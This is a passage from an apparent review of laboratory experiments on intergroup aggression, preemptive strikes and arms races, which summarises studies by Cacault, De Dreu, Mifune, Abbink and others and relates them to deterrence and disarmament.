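Some of the remaining harm may not have been hostile. Participants could not spend less than zero on harm, so any mistake, random choice or act of curiosity raised the average. Only about one in ten participants were paid for their decisions in the game, at five cents a unit, so some may not have thought carefully. Preferences and expectations together accounted for only 22% of the variation in harm when there was no threat. The same people presumably made similar mistakes with and without the threat, so the 5.9-unit drop is stronger evidence of fear than the remaining 16.6 units are of aggression.

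### Victims who could never retaliate

Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015), in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, let some groups attack others that could not retaliate. They put 144 students in Lausanne into groups of three. A third of the students could attack another group, a third were their victims, and the rest played an ordinary public-goods game for comparison. The victims could help one another but could not affect the attackers. The attackers had no reason to hurt them, since they could help their own group just as much without doing so.

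Each student had 30 units in each of six rounds, and the attackers could keep them or invest them in three projects:

- Project A doubled the money and shared it among the group, at the experimenters' expense.
- Project B paid the group the same amount, but the extra money came from the victims.
- Project C paid nobody. It destroyed the unit and took another from the victims.

The attackers put about 9 units into A, 5 into B and 1 into C. Cacault and colleagues call putting units into B or C "strong aggression", because it hurt the victims without benefiting the attackers more than A would have, and it could not have been revenge or self-defence.

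A student who didn't care what happened to the victims might have picked B over A at random, so Cacault and colleagues asked the students afterwards to explain their choices. Of the 33 who had used B, 12 said they wanted to harm the other group while benefiting their own, another 5 simply wanted to harm it, and only 3 said they had been indifferent. Six others wrongly thought B was the safest or most profitable project, and the reasons people give after the event aren't fully reliable. Project C is harder to explain away because it also hurt the student's own group. Eighteen of the 48 attackers used it at some point, most of them more than once, but it received only about 3% of the money. Some people will pay a little to hurt a helpless group for its own sake, but far more will do so if their own group also benefits.

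This seems to directly contradict the idea that people leave harmless groups alone. Cacault and colleagues thought deterrence explained the difference. Both groups can do harm in Halevy's game, so players may hold back because they expect retaliation, whereas nobody could retaliate in Cacault's game, so nothing held the attackers back.

Their experiment can't establish this by itself, because it had no version in which the victims could hit back. They compared their students with people who had played a different game in another laboratory. Columbus and colleagues later made the comparison within a single game, and participants did less harm when the other side could not harm them. If the Democrats had been holding back out of fear of retaliation, they should have done more.

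The amounts spent were also more similar than the two teams' conclusions suggest. The Lausanne students spent roughly 17% of their money on Project B and 3% on C, while the Democrats spent 16.6% on harm when the Republicans were powerless. Columbus and colleagues emphasised that harm was lower than it had been under threat, while Cacault and colleagues emphasised that it was higher than zero.

Full peace in the experiment by Böhm and colleagues is therefore the exception. An opponent who makes no hostile decisions does not guarantee peace, since the attackers in Lausanne took from victims who could only keep their money or help each other.

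Other features of the Lausanne game may have encouraged aggression. Two of the three projects were harmful, so a student who wanted to try every project would do some damage. Each unit invested in Project B cost the victims one unit in total, compared with one and a half in the game with Democrats and Republicans, which may have made it easier to excuse. The students also played six rounds with the same partners and learned after each round how much their group had invested in each project. The Democrats' guesses suggest that people attack partly because they expect their partners to, so seeing that a partner had already attacked could have led more students to do the same.

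The attackers also cooperated better with each other than students who had nobody to attack. In the comparison groups, contributions fell by about 1.9 units per round, as they usually do when people lose patience with free-riders. In the attacking groups, they fell by only about 0.5. Cacault and colleagues take this as support for the theory that cooperation within groups and aggression between them reinforce each other. The attackers' overall contributions were also 21% higher, but that difference was only marginally significant, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the slower decline.

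The victims could respond only by changing how much they contributed to their own group. Their contributions fell by about 0.8 units per round, less than half as fast as in the comparison groups. Keeping contributions up did not protect them, and it didn't depend on how much they had just lost or expected to lose next. Knowing that another group could attack them seems to have been enough to make them do it. Taking away a rival's means of retaliation may therefore leave it more united, and more productive if it can also build something of its own.

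### Fear without deterrence

All these results leave a large part of the question open, because deterrence had almost no role in the games. The Democrats and Republicans played only once, and neither side saw the other's choice until it was too late to respond. A Democrat's decision to attack or hold back therefore didn't change how much harm the group suffered. The Republicans were a threat, but they could not retaliate because they had no way to single out those who had harmed them first.

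In the terms of the strike inequality, cancelling the Republicans' harm removed D, the loss that the Democrats expected from an attack. There was no deterrent, qL, to reduce. There was no G either, since the Democrats could earn as much by helping each other. Someone who cared only about money had no reason to harm anyone, with or without the threat. So the drop from 22.5 to 16.6 measures how much fear and resentment add to aggression, but not whether they outweigh deterrence.

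Fear of being attacked made the Democrats attack more, even though attacking did nothing to reduce the danger. A calculating player would attack out of fear only if striking first prevented the other side's attack, as it does in Schelling's models. A state may therefore be expecting too much if it relies on its rival to notice that a first strike would be pointless.

To test fear and deterrence together, researchers would need attackers who could profit from attacking, victims who saw the attack before deciding whether to retaliate, and some rounds in which the victims could not retaliate. When victims could retaliate, fear would increase aggression and deterrence would reduce it.

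Deterrence is easier to find outside the laboratory, where conflicts don't end after one round. Columbus and colleagues cite research on the Waorani of Ecuador, where the main consequence for the fiercest warriors, who joined many raids, was that others didn't want to live with them because enemies might raid them in return. The victims' ability to hit back gave the raiders' own neighbours a reason to restrain them.

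A longer conflict also gives groups a reason to attack that a single round doesn't, because hitting a threatening opponent hard may earn them a reputation for toughness, which could discourage later attacks. Columbus and colleagues think their experiment may therefore have underestimated how much people respond to threats. By the same argument, it may have underestimated how much they respond to disarmament, because a reputation for toughness is less valuable when nobody nearby can attack.

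### When attacking pays

De Dreu, Gross and colleagues designed a game in which attackers could profit (*In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*). They divided 276 people into groups of three and matched each group of attackers with a group of defenders. Each person had 20 experimental euros per round and chose how much to put into their group's pool. Money in both pools was lost. If the attackers' pool was larger, the attackers took everything the defenders had kept and shared it equally. Otherwise everyone kept what they hadn't spent.

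The defenders could block an attack but couldn't take anything from the attackers, so the attackers faced no threat of retaliation. They could lose only the money they put in. If people attacked only out of fear, the attackers would have put nothing into their pool and everyone would have ended with 20.

Attackers put in at least something in nearly three-quarters of their decisions in the ordinary rounds. This is far from full peace, and the obvious difference is that they had something to gain. That gave them a reason to attack even if they did not dislike the other group or feel threatened by it.

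Most of the attacks failed. Attackers won only 22.5% of the ordinary rounds, compared with the roughly 32% expected if players cared only about their average earnings. Defenders contributed more than attackers, and almost all of them contributed something. Their ability to resist protected them, rather than any ability to retaliate. If they had been unable to contribute, one attacker could have captured all 60 of the defenders' euros by contributing a single euro. A rival that loses its power to retaliate but keeps good defences is in a much better position than one that loses both.

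De Dreu and colleagues then asked why attacking was so difficult. In one experiment, they let group members fine each other after seeing who had contributed. For each euro the punisher gave up, the other member lost three. The share of attackers who put in nothing fell from 23% to 13%, but the attackers wasted more money and didn't win more often, so willingness to fight wasn't the main problem.

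In the other experiment, the members of each group decided one after another instead of all at once, and each could see what the earlier ones had done. The attackers' success rate rose from 20% to 35%. An attack that is even slightly too small loses everything put into it. If the defenders have 15 euros in their pool, an attack with 15 fails and an attack with 16 wins 45. So attackers do best if they all attack or all hold back, and it helps to see whether somebody has already committed. Defenders have to defend every time, so they have less need to coordinate, and deciding in sequence didn't significantly change how much they contributed.

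Members moved in sequence within each group, but the attackers didn't move before the defenders. The experiment is therefore closer to evidence for the value of leadership within a group than for an advantage to the side that moves first. De Dreu and colleagues compare the sequence to a wolf pack that surrounds its prey and waits for a senior wolf to begin. The evidence for this explanation is decent but not overwhelming, since groups whose members made similar contributions won more often, but the correlation was only 0.30.

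De Dreu and colleagues conclude that outsiders who want to limit conflict should disrupt whatever helps attackers coordinate, such as leadership, communications and infrastructure. This would weaken attacks more than defences, so it might make a potential aggressor less dangerous without making it a tempting target. But retaliation is also an attack, and may need the same coordination. Wohlstetter thought a retaliating force had to overcome several obstacles, including getting the order to fire, so a state that cuts its rival's communications could be preparing to attack it.

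Some reasons for attacking have nothing to do with the victim. *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* reports that attackers in a similar game spent about 40% more on attacks when their own environment was unpredictable than when it was predictable, even though the defenders had not become weaker or more threatening.

De Dreu and colleagues checked their success rates against real conflicts. In disputes since 1816 between a state that wanted to change the status quo and one that wanted to preserve it, the challenger won or got a compromise in 239 of the 1,296 cases with a clear outcome, or 18%. Most of the rest ended in stalemate. Companies have done better, succeeding in about 40% of 1,637 attempts to buy another firm against its board's wishes. Among large industrial companies in the 1980s, 35% of hostile takeovers went through, compared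 with 94% of friendly ones.

In the newspaper industry, 53% of hostile bids succeeded. De Dreu and colleagues suggest that smaller companies may have lacked defences such as "poison pills", which make a company more expensive for an unwanted buyer. That fits the idea that weak defences let attackers win, but newspapers differ from other industries in many ways. Success rates, like counts of wars, also leave out the attacks that good defences prevented.

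### Harmless victims outside the laboratory

The most serious evidence against the idea that harmless groups are safe comes from mass killings. Rusch discusses a model by Esteban and colleagues in which whoever holds power in a divided country can decide to kill members of the opposing group. The incentive is stronger when the economy depends on natural resources, because oil keeps its value after the people living above it are killed. It is weaker when people's labour is more productive, because killing them then brings a smaller gain, and when a civil war would be more destructive, because the deterrent is then stronger. Data on countries and ethnic groups fit these predictions, although they show only correlations.

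Rusch points out that several genocides don't fit the model, because the victims were defenceless and posed no realistic threat. His examples are the Holocaust, the Islamic State's atrocities against the Yazidis and the genocide of the Rohingya. These few cases are little help in estimating how often harmless groups are left in peace, but they disprove any general claim that people attack only those who can hurt them.

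They are easier to reconcile with the experiments if what matters is the threat people perceive. Böhm and colleagues found that hostility depended on whether people saw their own group as attacking or defending itself, and in a laboratory the experimenter can make sure they see this accurately. In politics, leaders and broadcasters strongly influence what people see. Cacault and colleagues give the example of Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines, the Rwandan station that inflamed the division between Hutus and Tutsis and helped Hutus feel justified in committing murder. A government that disarms to reassure its neighbour can't rely on the neighbour's broadcasters to report that it has disarmed.

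## Are first strikes driven by fear or by gain?

Attacking the Republicans could not protect the Democrats, but in most real conflicts a side that strikes first hopes to stop the other from striking. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced the Preemptive Strike Game, in which an attack costs the attacker money and removes the victim's ability to attack. A player can therefore have a selfish reason to strike out of fear, but not for gain.

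### How the game works

In one version of a first-strike game, which Mifune and colleagues ran in 2017, two anonymous players each start with 1,000 yen and have 30 seconds to decide whether to press a red button on a computer screen. Pressing it costs 100 yen, destroys 500 yen of the other player's money and disables the other player's button, so the victim can't retaliate.

| What happens | You finish with | The other player finishes with |
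|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | 1,000 yen | 1,000 yen |
| You press first | 900 yen | 500 yen |
| The other player presses first | 500 yen | 900 yen |

A player who cares only about money and trusts the other player not to press will never press, because pressing reduces their 1,000 yen to 900. Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game* describes pressing as an attempt to eliminate a potential enemy's power to attack, which makes sense only if the player thinks the enemy might use it.

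How much suspicion does it take? Suppose the other player will press with probability p, and that if both press, each has an even chance of being faster. Waiting is worth 1,000 − 500p. Pressing brings 900 if the other player waits and 700 on average if both press, so it is worth 900 − 200p. Pressing is better if p is above one third. In general, if pressing costs c and the victim loses v, pressing is better if

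p > 2c/(c + v)

Each player should therefore do whatever they expect the other to do, which is the trap that caught Schelling's householder and burglar.

In 2017, 19% of the 176 players pressed. That is well below the break-even point of one third, so on average they would have earned more by waiting. In the 2013 version, players had 1,500 yen and could lose 1,000 of it, which lowers the break-even point to 18%. About half of them pressed in the first experiment. At that rate, an equally fast player could expect about 1,175 yen from pressing and only 1,000 from waiting, so the players' fear was reasonable because so many of them pressed.

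Mifune and colleagues suspect that people pressed more in 2013 because they had more to lose, although nobody had varied the damage within a single experiment. In *Vasopressin enhances human preemptive strike in both males and females* (2019), Kawada, Nagasawa and colleagues made attacking expensive. It cost 700 yen out of 3,000, and the victim lost 2,500. The break-even point was 44%, but only 14% of players given a placebo pressed, compared with 31% of those who had inhaled vasopressin, a hormone involved in territorial defence in animals. Both groups faced the same stakes, so people can differ a good deal in how readily they strike at the same threat.

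Confidence may also matter. In 2017, 30% of men and 5% of women pressed. One explanation Mifune and colleagues suggest is that the men may have expected to be faster. Being certain of pressing first lowers a player's break-even point from 33% to 20%. However, other experiments with the game found no clear difference between men and women.

### Taking away one player's button

A player might also press the button out of spite, since the attacker finishes 400 yen ahead of the victim. To separate spite from fear, Simunovic and colleagues gave some players an opponent who had no button. Only one of these 26 players attacked, compared with about half when both players could attack. So almost all the attacks seemed to come from fear, although 26 people is a small sample.

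Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, repeated the comparison with 140 university students in China. Each had 150 coins, and pressing the button cost the attacker 10 and the victim 100, the same proportions as in 2013. When both players had a button, 56.5% pressed it, compared with 32.4% when only one player had a button. Attacks were again much less common without the threat, but the rate was still more than half as high.

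Players also rated how worried they were that the other person would press, averaging 4.9 out of 10 when the other person could and 1.9 when they couldn't. More worried players were more likely to press. Players' hope that the other person would hold back was also higher when that person could press. Liu and colleagues conclude that this hope made people less likely to attack, but the evidence is weaker because hope didn't predict pressing in their simpler analysis and its effect in the fuller one was only just distinguishable from zero. Players gave all these ratings after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice.

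Mifune and colleagues asked players how satisfied they would be if both players held back, and how satisfied if they attacked successfully. Only five of the 176 preferred the successful attack. Of the 34 who had attacked, 17 said they would have been happier if both players had held back, and another 12 said they would have been equally satisfied with either outcome. So most attackers had no wish to come out ahead of a victim, and half had given up an outcome they preferred because they didn't trust the other player to hold back.

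### A button that disarms

The red button both disarms the other player and does serious damage, so a press alone doesn't show which of the two the attacker wanted. Researchers therefore added a blue button that also disarms the other player. Pressing it costs the same small amount as pressing the red one, and the other player loses only that amount.

*War or Peace?* (Jing, Gries and colleagues, 2017) used it with American, Chinese and Japanese students, and Liu and colleagues used it in a second round of their experiment.

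| Players | Starting money | Red: presser loses | Red: other player loses | Blue: each player loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' students | 150 coins | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| American students | 14 dollars | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Chinese students | 46 yuan | 5 | 46 | 5 |
| Japanese students | 1,000 yen | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

A player who wants only protection has no reason to prefer red to blue. A player who chooses red when blue is available wants the other player to lose more, or at least doesn't care if they do.

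In the second round of Liu and colleagues' study, everyone could press red, press blue or wait. Players whose opponent had no button in the first round faced no threat in this round either.

| | Both players can attack | Only one player can attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed red when it was the only button | 56.5% | 32.4% |
| Pressed red when blue was available | 13.0% | 16.9% |
| Pressed blue | 46.4% | 11.3% |
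| Waited when blue was available | 40.6% | 71.8% |

Under threat, 39 of 69 players pressed the red button in the first round, but only nine did in the second. At least 30 of the 39 therefore stopped pressing it once they had a gentler way to disarm their opponent. The share who pressed a button hardly changed, at 59%. People still wanted to remove the threat, but most did not want to ruin their opponent.

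The threat also made no detectable difference to how many people chose red over blue. It raised the demand for disarmament from 11% to 46% without raising the demand for damage. This is the best laboratory evidence that someone who weakens a rival's ability to strike may not want to hurt that rival.

Jing and colleagues let students who had pressed the red button switch to a blue one, which would protect them just as well for the same price. In each country more than half switched, whatever the opponent's nationality. But students were less willing to switch when they faced a foreigner, and Chinese and Japanese students were the least willing when they faced each other. Of all the Chinese students, 15% kept the red button against a Japanese opponent, and 24% of all the Japanese students kept it against a Chinese one. Jing and colleagues call these rates quite low, but the students who kept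 red chose to leave a stranger with nothing when they could have protected themselves without doing so.

Nationality affected the first decision as well. Chinese students pressed red 20 percentage points more often against Japanese opponents than against other Chinese, and Japanese students pressed it 25 points more often against Chinese opponents than against other Japanese. The Americans treated all three nationalities alike. All players had the same button and were equally dangerous, so the difference must have come from what the students believed or felt about each other.

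The American students expected about half of their opponents to press, and the Japanese students expected 62% of Chinese opponents to. Pressing is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 25% with the American payoffs, or above 18% with the Japanese payoffs. A purely selfish player with average expectations would therefore have pressed every time. Many students waited anyway, and Jing and colleagues suggest that fairness or moral scruples held them back.

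News coverage may influence first strikes. In a second experiment, 127 American adults watched one of two real CNN interviews about trade with China. Those who saw the more hostile interview pressed red against Chinese opponents 13 points more often than against Japanese opponents. Among those who saw the friendlier one, the gap was 3 points, which could be chance. The difference between the two gaps was only marginally significant. Anger about China's rise seemed to explain the effect better than mistrust of the Chinese did, so fear may not have been the only motive.

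Kashihara and Shimizu (2024) object that a player who switches to blue afterwards may be having second thoughts, so the switch would be weak evidence of why they pressed red. Their game offers both an attack and a shield from the start and has no race to be first. Each player has 500 points. An attack costs 100 and takes 400 from the other player, while a shield costs 100 and blocks any attack. The shield does not harm the other player, and attacking gives no protection, so if both players attack, both end up with nothing.

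Among 1,153 Japanese adults, 42% bought the shield when they faced another Japanese person and 48% when they faced an immigrant, a difference that fell just short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. About 13% attacked in each case, close to the share of Liu's students who preferred red to blue. This supports the view that most people who act under threat want safety. Shield buyers also overpaid, because with 13% of players attacking, a player without a shield would lose about 53 points on average, roughly half the shield's price.

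In Liu and colleagues' game, pressing the blue button rules out any further attack by either player. Most pre-emptive investment leaves the investor able to attack. A state that destroys its rival's missiles, for example, keeps its own and can decide later what to do with them. So the experiments show that many people will pay to end a threat, but not what the same people would do next if they alone were still armed.

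### Three against one

In states and companies, groups decide whether to strike first, and groups tend to be less cooperative than individuals in some other games. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) expected people to strike more often at a group than at an individual, because groups seem more threatening. In their experiment, 399 students played either alone or in groups of three. Each student had 500 yen, and a strike cost every member of the attacking side 100 yen and every member of the other side 400 yen. The groups talked privately for five minutes before deciding.

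The test statistics in their paper correspond to these shares of players or groups who pressed:

| | Against one person | Against three people |
|---|---|---|
| One person deciding | 42% | 34% |
| Three people deciding | 72% | 44% |

The prediction failed. Groups that faced a single person attacked most. Groups were no more aggressive towards each other than individuals were, and individuals who faced a group were not especially likely to strike.

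One explanation Mifune, Hizen and colleagues offer is that a lone attacker could destroy 1,200 yen of the group's money, while the group could destroy only 400 yen of the attacker's. But each member stood to lose 400 yen whether they faced one person or three, so this explanation works only if members were thinking about the group's total loss. The groups may also have assumed, wrongly, that a lone opponent would panic and attack. This is more plausible, and would mean that the groups attacked because they were afraid a frightened opponent would attack them. The researchers couldn't test this because they didn't ask participants what they expected.

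Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023), in *Do groups fight more?*, found the same pattern in a game where fear gave nobody a reason to attack. Each side chose between a safe payment of 52 tokens per person and a contest for a prize worth 200 per person. If the sides disagreed, a coin toss decided whether they fought, so choosing peace never exposed anyone to a surprise attack. In the contest, each side's chance of winning equalled its share of total spending, and neither side got its spending back. The contest was worth 50 tokens per person if both sides spent sensibly, but in practice they spent too much and earned only 20 to 34.

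Individuals facing individuals chose to fight 55% of the time, and pairs facing pairs 56%. The figure rose to 63% when pairs could choose to stay together from one round to the next. When pairs faced a single opponent, members of the pairs chose to fight 71% of the time and the lone players only 42%.

Being in a group therefore doesn't seem to make people start more fights in general. Whom they face and how well the group works together matter more. Partners who took a long time to agree on how much to spend were less keen to fight again. People who said they had a strong need to belong were more likely to choose conflict, but mainly when they had a partner.

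Pairs had no real advantage over a lone opponent, winning 50.4% of their contests, yet many believed their chances were better than even. This overconfidence explains only part of their aggression. Ke and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy fighting alongside a partner more when the opponent has none, or may mind less about targeting someone who is alone. If so, a rival that looks weak may attract attacks even when its weakness gives the attacker no advantage, and an investment that visibly weakens a rival could attract attacks in the same way.

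Other experiments also provide little evidence that groups are quicker to strike out of fear. In Kawada and colleagues' study, 12.5% of pairs given a placebo attacked another pair, about the same as the rate for individuals. When one partner wanted to attack and the other wanted to do nothing, the pair tended not to attack. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) reports that in a group version of the game, a threat made people more fearful and more hopeful but did not change how often they struck.

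### Attacks on people who pose no threat

The hardest result to interpret is that 32.4% of Liu's students attacked a player who had no button. If they all acted out of spite, disarmament would offer much less safety than the one attack in 26 suggests. But the instructions told players to protect their capital and described pressing the button as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss. Some students may have followed this advice without noticing that the other player couldn't cause one.

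Two details support this reading. Players whose opponent had no button had no reason to worry about being attacked, yet they rated their worry at 1.9 out of 10 on average. When the blue button became available, 11% of them paid for protection from an opponent who couldn't hurt them. Liu and colleagues had already excluded 11 participants who hadn't read or understood the rules, but they may have missed others who were confused. The share who chose red over blue with no threat, 16.9%, is probably a better estimate of how many wanted to do damage, though it too may include mistakes.

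The students in Jing and colleagues' study also said they were unlikely to attack an opponent who couldn't attack them. Their average answers were between about 2 and 2.8 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). The question was hypothetical, though, and it is embarrassing to admit that one would attack unprovoked.

In the experiments described so far, nobody could profit from attacking. *A Study of the Triggers of Conflict and Emotional Reactions* (Caldara, McBride and colleagues, 2017) compared fear and gain as motives. Participants first earned 10 dollars each by doing sums. In the basic version, one person could then pay a dollar to destroy as much of another person's money as they liked, and the victim could do nothing. Three of 43 people (7%) did so. When both people could destroy each other's money, 18% attacked. When only one person could attack but kept whatever they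 took, 72% attacked.

The effect of fear was only borderline significant, and the design probably understated it, because destroying the other person's money didn't stop them from destroying yours. Attack rates were often much higher in the Preemptive Strike Game, where attacking does bring safety. Caldara and colleagues also warn that the results depend on the amounts they chose. An attacker who could keep only part of the money might have been less tempted. Still, the difference between 7% and 72% is large, and the victim was equally helpless in both cases.

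Even then, people showed some restraint. More than a quarter of those who could have paid one dollar to take 10 took nothing, and those who took money left their victims about four dollars on average. Another 20% of people destroyed money for no profit when there was a one-in-three chance that the computer would destroy some anyway, so the victim couldn't tell who was responsible. Attackers may therefore be bolder when they can hide, although few people were involved.

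In their 2017 paper, Mifune and colleagues connect the game to the dispute over Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which bars the country from using military force to settle international conflicts. Supporters think the article promotes peace, while opponents think it tempts potential enemies to intimidate Japan. The 2013 comparison supports the first view, since people almost never attacked a player without a button, but they had nothing to gain by attacking. Caldara's experiment supports the second, since 72% of people robbed a defenceless stranger when they could keep the money. Neither experiment shows how many of those people would have held back if their victims could have retaliated.

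## What happens when both sides can build up weapons?

In the red-button games, players either had a working weapon from the start or never got one. Most real rivals have to build their weapons, which takes time and lets each side watch the other. Economists have studied this with many-round games in which players can arm, attack, or wait and see.

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, had pairs of players earn money side by side over many rounds. In any round, either player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost everything earned so far, earned very little from then on and could no longer strike. Attackers gained only safety, so selfish players who expected others to be equally selfish had no reason to attack, but as many as 80% of players did.

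Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game and found that people strongly feared others would attack out of pure nastiness, but did not do so themselves. Mifune and colleagues later found the same in their single-round game. When there are more rounds, a player who could have attacked in the previous round and didn't gives some evidence of being peaceful. Abbink and de Haan found that mutual trust made players considerably less hostile.

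### An arms race in the laboratory

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2021), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons that players had to buy. The figures here come from the discussion paper (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019). They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player chose between two lotteries that paid from 1.70 to 3.40 Australian dollars, then decided whether to buy one "rocket" for $1 and whether to pay $1.50 to strike. Rockets took effect one round after purchase, so in the last round players could only decide whether to strike.

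The effect of a strike depended on who had more rockets:

- If the better-armed player struck, the other lost all lottery winnings so far, kept only 10% of later ones and could never strike.
- If the weaker player struck, the same happened to the striker and the other player was unharmed.
- If both had the same number, a strike by either ruined both.

Equal stockpiles therefore work like two secure second strikes, while a lead of a single rocket removes all of the other player's retaliatory capacity.

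Perfectly rational, selfish players would never buy a rocket. In round 13 a strike costs $1.50 and brings in nothing, so nobody strikes. Rockets bought in round 12 would therefore be useless, so nobody buys them, and without future rockets to prevent, nobody has a reason to strike in round 12 either. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1, in all four versions of the game.

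In the open version, both players started with nothing and could see each other's stockpiles, which they couldn't do in the hidden version. In the third version, one player had a head start of half a rocket, so the stockpiles could never be equal. The fourth version kept the head start but let the players trade: each round, they received $7 if they could agree on how to divide it.

| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets per player | The same, in pairs without a strike |
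|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open stockpiles | 29 | 13 (45%) | $7.22 | $10.38 |
| Hidden stockpiles | 29 | 3 (10%) | $7.60 | $7.96 |
| Head start | 30 | 21 (70%) | $2.43 | $3.17 |
| Head start with trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | $3.27 | $3.63 |

### Why a balance of power kept the peace

With open stockpiles, both players bought a rocket in every round in 12 of the 29 pairs, and none of these pairs fought. Keeping level cost each of these players $12, roughly 40% of what 12 average lotteries would pay. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead, and in 13 of those the leader struck, usually at the first opportunity.

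A leader could have a reason to strike without wishing the other player any harm. Suppose one player has a rocket in round 2 and the other has none. If the second player then starts to buy, the first may need another ten rockets to stay level, which would cost $10, while a strike costs $1.50 and ends the race. Six of the 13 strikes came in round 2, when one player had bought a rocket and the other hadn't. Some of the victims may have held off buying because they wanted to avoid an arms race.

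Strikes were even more common when one player had a head start (70%, against 45% in the open version), though the difference was only just statistically significant. The player with the head start struck immediately in nine pairs and later in another eight. In four more pairs, that player neither armed nor struck at the beginning, and the weaker player overtook them and attacked.

The favoured player could stay safe more cheaply by buying one rocket for $1 and watching. A player who is half a rocket behind can take the lead with one purchase, but a player who is one and a half rockets behind needs two, and the leader can see the first and strike before the second takes effect. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs in this version kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets at some point, while 15 of the 21 strikes happened when the gap was only half a rocket. Part of this pattern is automatic,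 because nine favoured players struck before anyone could have widened the gap. But it suggests that a big lead can make the leader less likely to strike, as Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model also predicts for a different reason. In their model the weaker side can still do some damage, whereas here it can do none, and the leader can safely wait only because there will be time to react.

In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) had players bargain over money and fight if they couldn't agree. Unequal strength made fights more likely when both players had to name their own demands, but it made no significant difference when they only had to accept or reject a proposed division that already took their strengths into account. In that second case, the weaker player chose to fight more often than the stronger one, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's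 *The Role of Power Imbalance for the Emergence of Conflict*. So some of the danger seems to come from not knowing what the other side will settle for.

Trade also made an imbalance safer. Players who agreed on a division usually took $3.50 each, about a dollar more than a lottery paid on average, and a strike ended all further trade. Over ten or eleven rounds, a striker would lose about as much in trade as it could save on rockets. Bargaining may also have built trust between the players, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the money. In the pairs that stayed at peace, bargaining failed only four times in 228 attempts, and the better-armed player hardly ever got a larger share. However, trade did not reduce spending on rockets.

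### Why hidden stockpiles deterred better

When players couldn't see each other's rockets, strikes fell from 45% of pairs to 10%. One player got ahead in 16 of these pairs, but none of those leaders attacked. All three strikes were between equally armed players and ruined both, and one of the three strikers later said it had been a mistake.

A leader who doesn't know it is ahead has to treat a defenceless opponent as if it might be fully armed. The strike inequality gives a rough idea of how much doubt is enough to deter a strike. For a player who has bought every rocket so far and expects to buy ten more, a strike would save about $8.50 after its own cost. But if the opponent has bought just as many rockets, the striker loses nearly all its lottery money, or about $28. The strike is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of an equally armed opponent is below about 30%. With only three rockets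 left to buy, a strike saves $1.50, and a 5% chance is enough to deter it. Players did face a real risk of meeting an armed opponent, since both sides kept arming to the end in seven of the 29 pairs.

Players spent about as much on rockets in the hidden version as in the open one, even though rockets an opponent can't see can't impress them. Abbink and colleagues conclude that people armed mainly as insurance. In the open and hidden versions, 82% of those who had bought rockets said afterwards that they wanted to be safe from a strike, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to attack. The spending comparison is not clear-cut, though, because strikes cut many arms races short in the open version. Among pairs that never fought, players spent more when their stockpiles were visible.

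People's stated motives are hard to reconcile with what they did once they were ahead. If nearly everyone with rockets bought them for safety, then so did most of the 13 leaders who struck in the open version. But at least three of the 13 weren't defending themselves, since they attacked in the last round, when their opponents could no longer hurt them. So even a rival that is confident about why the other side is arming should worry about what it will do with the weapons.

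Secrecy helped in this experiment partly because neither player could give it up. If players could reveal their stockpiles, the well-armed ones might do so, and anyone who didn't would start to look weak. Abbink and colleagues leave open whether people would keep their arms secret if they had the choice. The earlier argument that secrecy mostly helps a side that intends to attack was about an investment the rival doesn't know about, whereas these players knew the other could be arming.

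The result also suggests that pre-emptive investment need not destroy any weapons. A state that learns to locate or count its rival's hidden weapons may become more willing to attack, even if it hasn't added to its own arsenal.

### When more weapons make war more destructive

In the rocket game, war is equally ruinous whether it is fought with one rocket or twelve. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues tested what happens when the damage depends on how heavily both sides have armed.

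In one experiment, 108 students at George Mason University competed in pairs for a resource worth 100 experimental dollars per round. Each player bought between zero and five units of arms, saw what the other had bought, and chose whether to cooperate or fight. If both cooperated, they divided the resource in proportion to their arms, but had to pay for those arms again in every round. If either chose to fight, a lottery weighted by their arms picked a permanent winner, who took what was left of the resource after the fight in that round and all later ones. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so a match lasted four rounds on average.

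In one version, a fight always destroyed 10 of the 100. In the other, it destroyed 10 for every unit of arms the two players held. Suppose each player has two units, which cost 10 apiece. If they cooperate for four rounds, each earns 50 − 20 = 30 a round, or 120 altogether. If they fight and the damage is fixed, each can expect half of 90 for four rounds, minus a single payment of 20 for arms. That is 160, so fighting is better. If the damage depends on arms, a fight destroys 40 and leaves 60, so each can expect only 100 and cooperating is better.

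More generally, let Y be the value of the resource, n the number of rounds, w the price of a unit of arms, A the two players' total arms and φ the share of the resource a fight destroys. With fixed damage, cooperation pays if

nφY > (n − 1)wA

If φ is instead the share destroyed per unit of arms, the left-hand side also grows with A, which cancels out:

nφY > (n − 1)w

If the damage from a fight is fixed, more arms make an armed peace more expensive and so give players more reason to fight. If damage rises with arms, a build-up also makes fighting more destructive, which discourages it, and the two effects offset each other.

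Players chose to fight 72.4% of the time when the damage was fixed and 37.5% of the time when it depended on their weapons. Cooperation therefore more than doubled, from 27.6% of choices to 62.5%. Smith and colleagues describe this as an increase of "nearly a third", by which they mean about 32 percentage points, judging by their statistical test.

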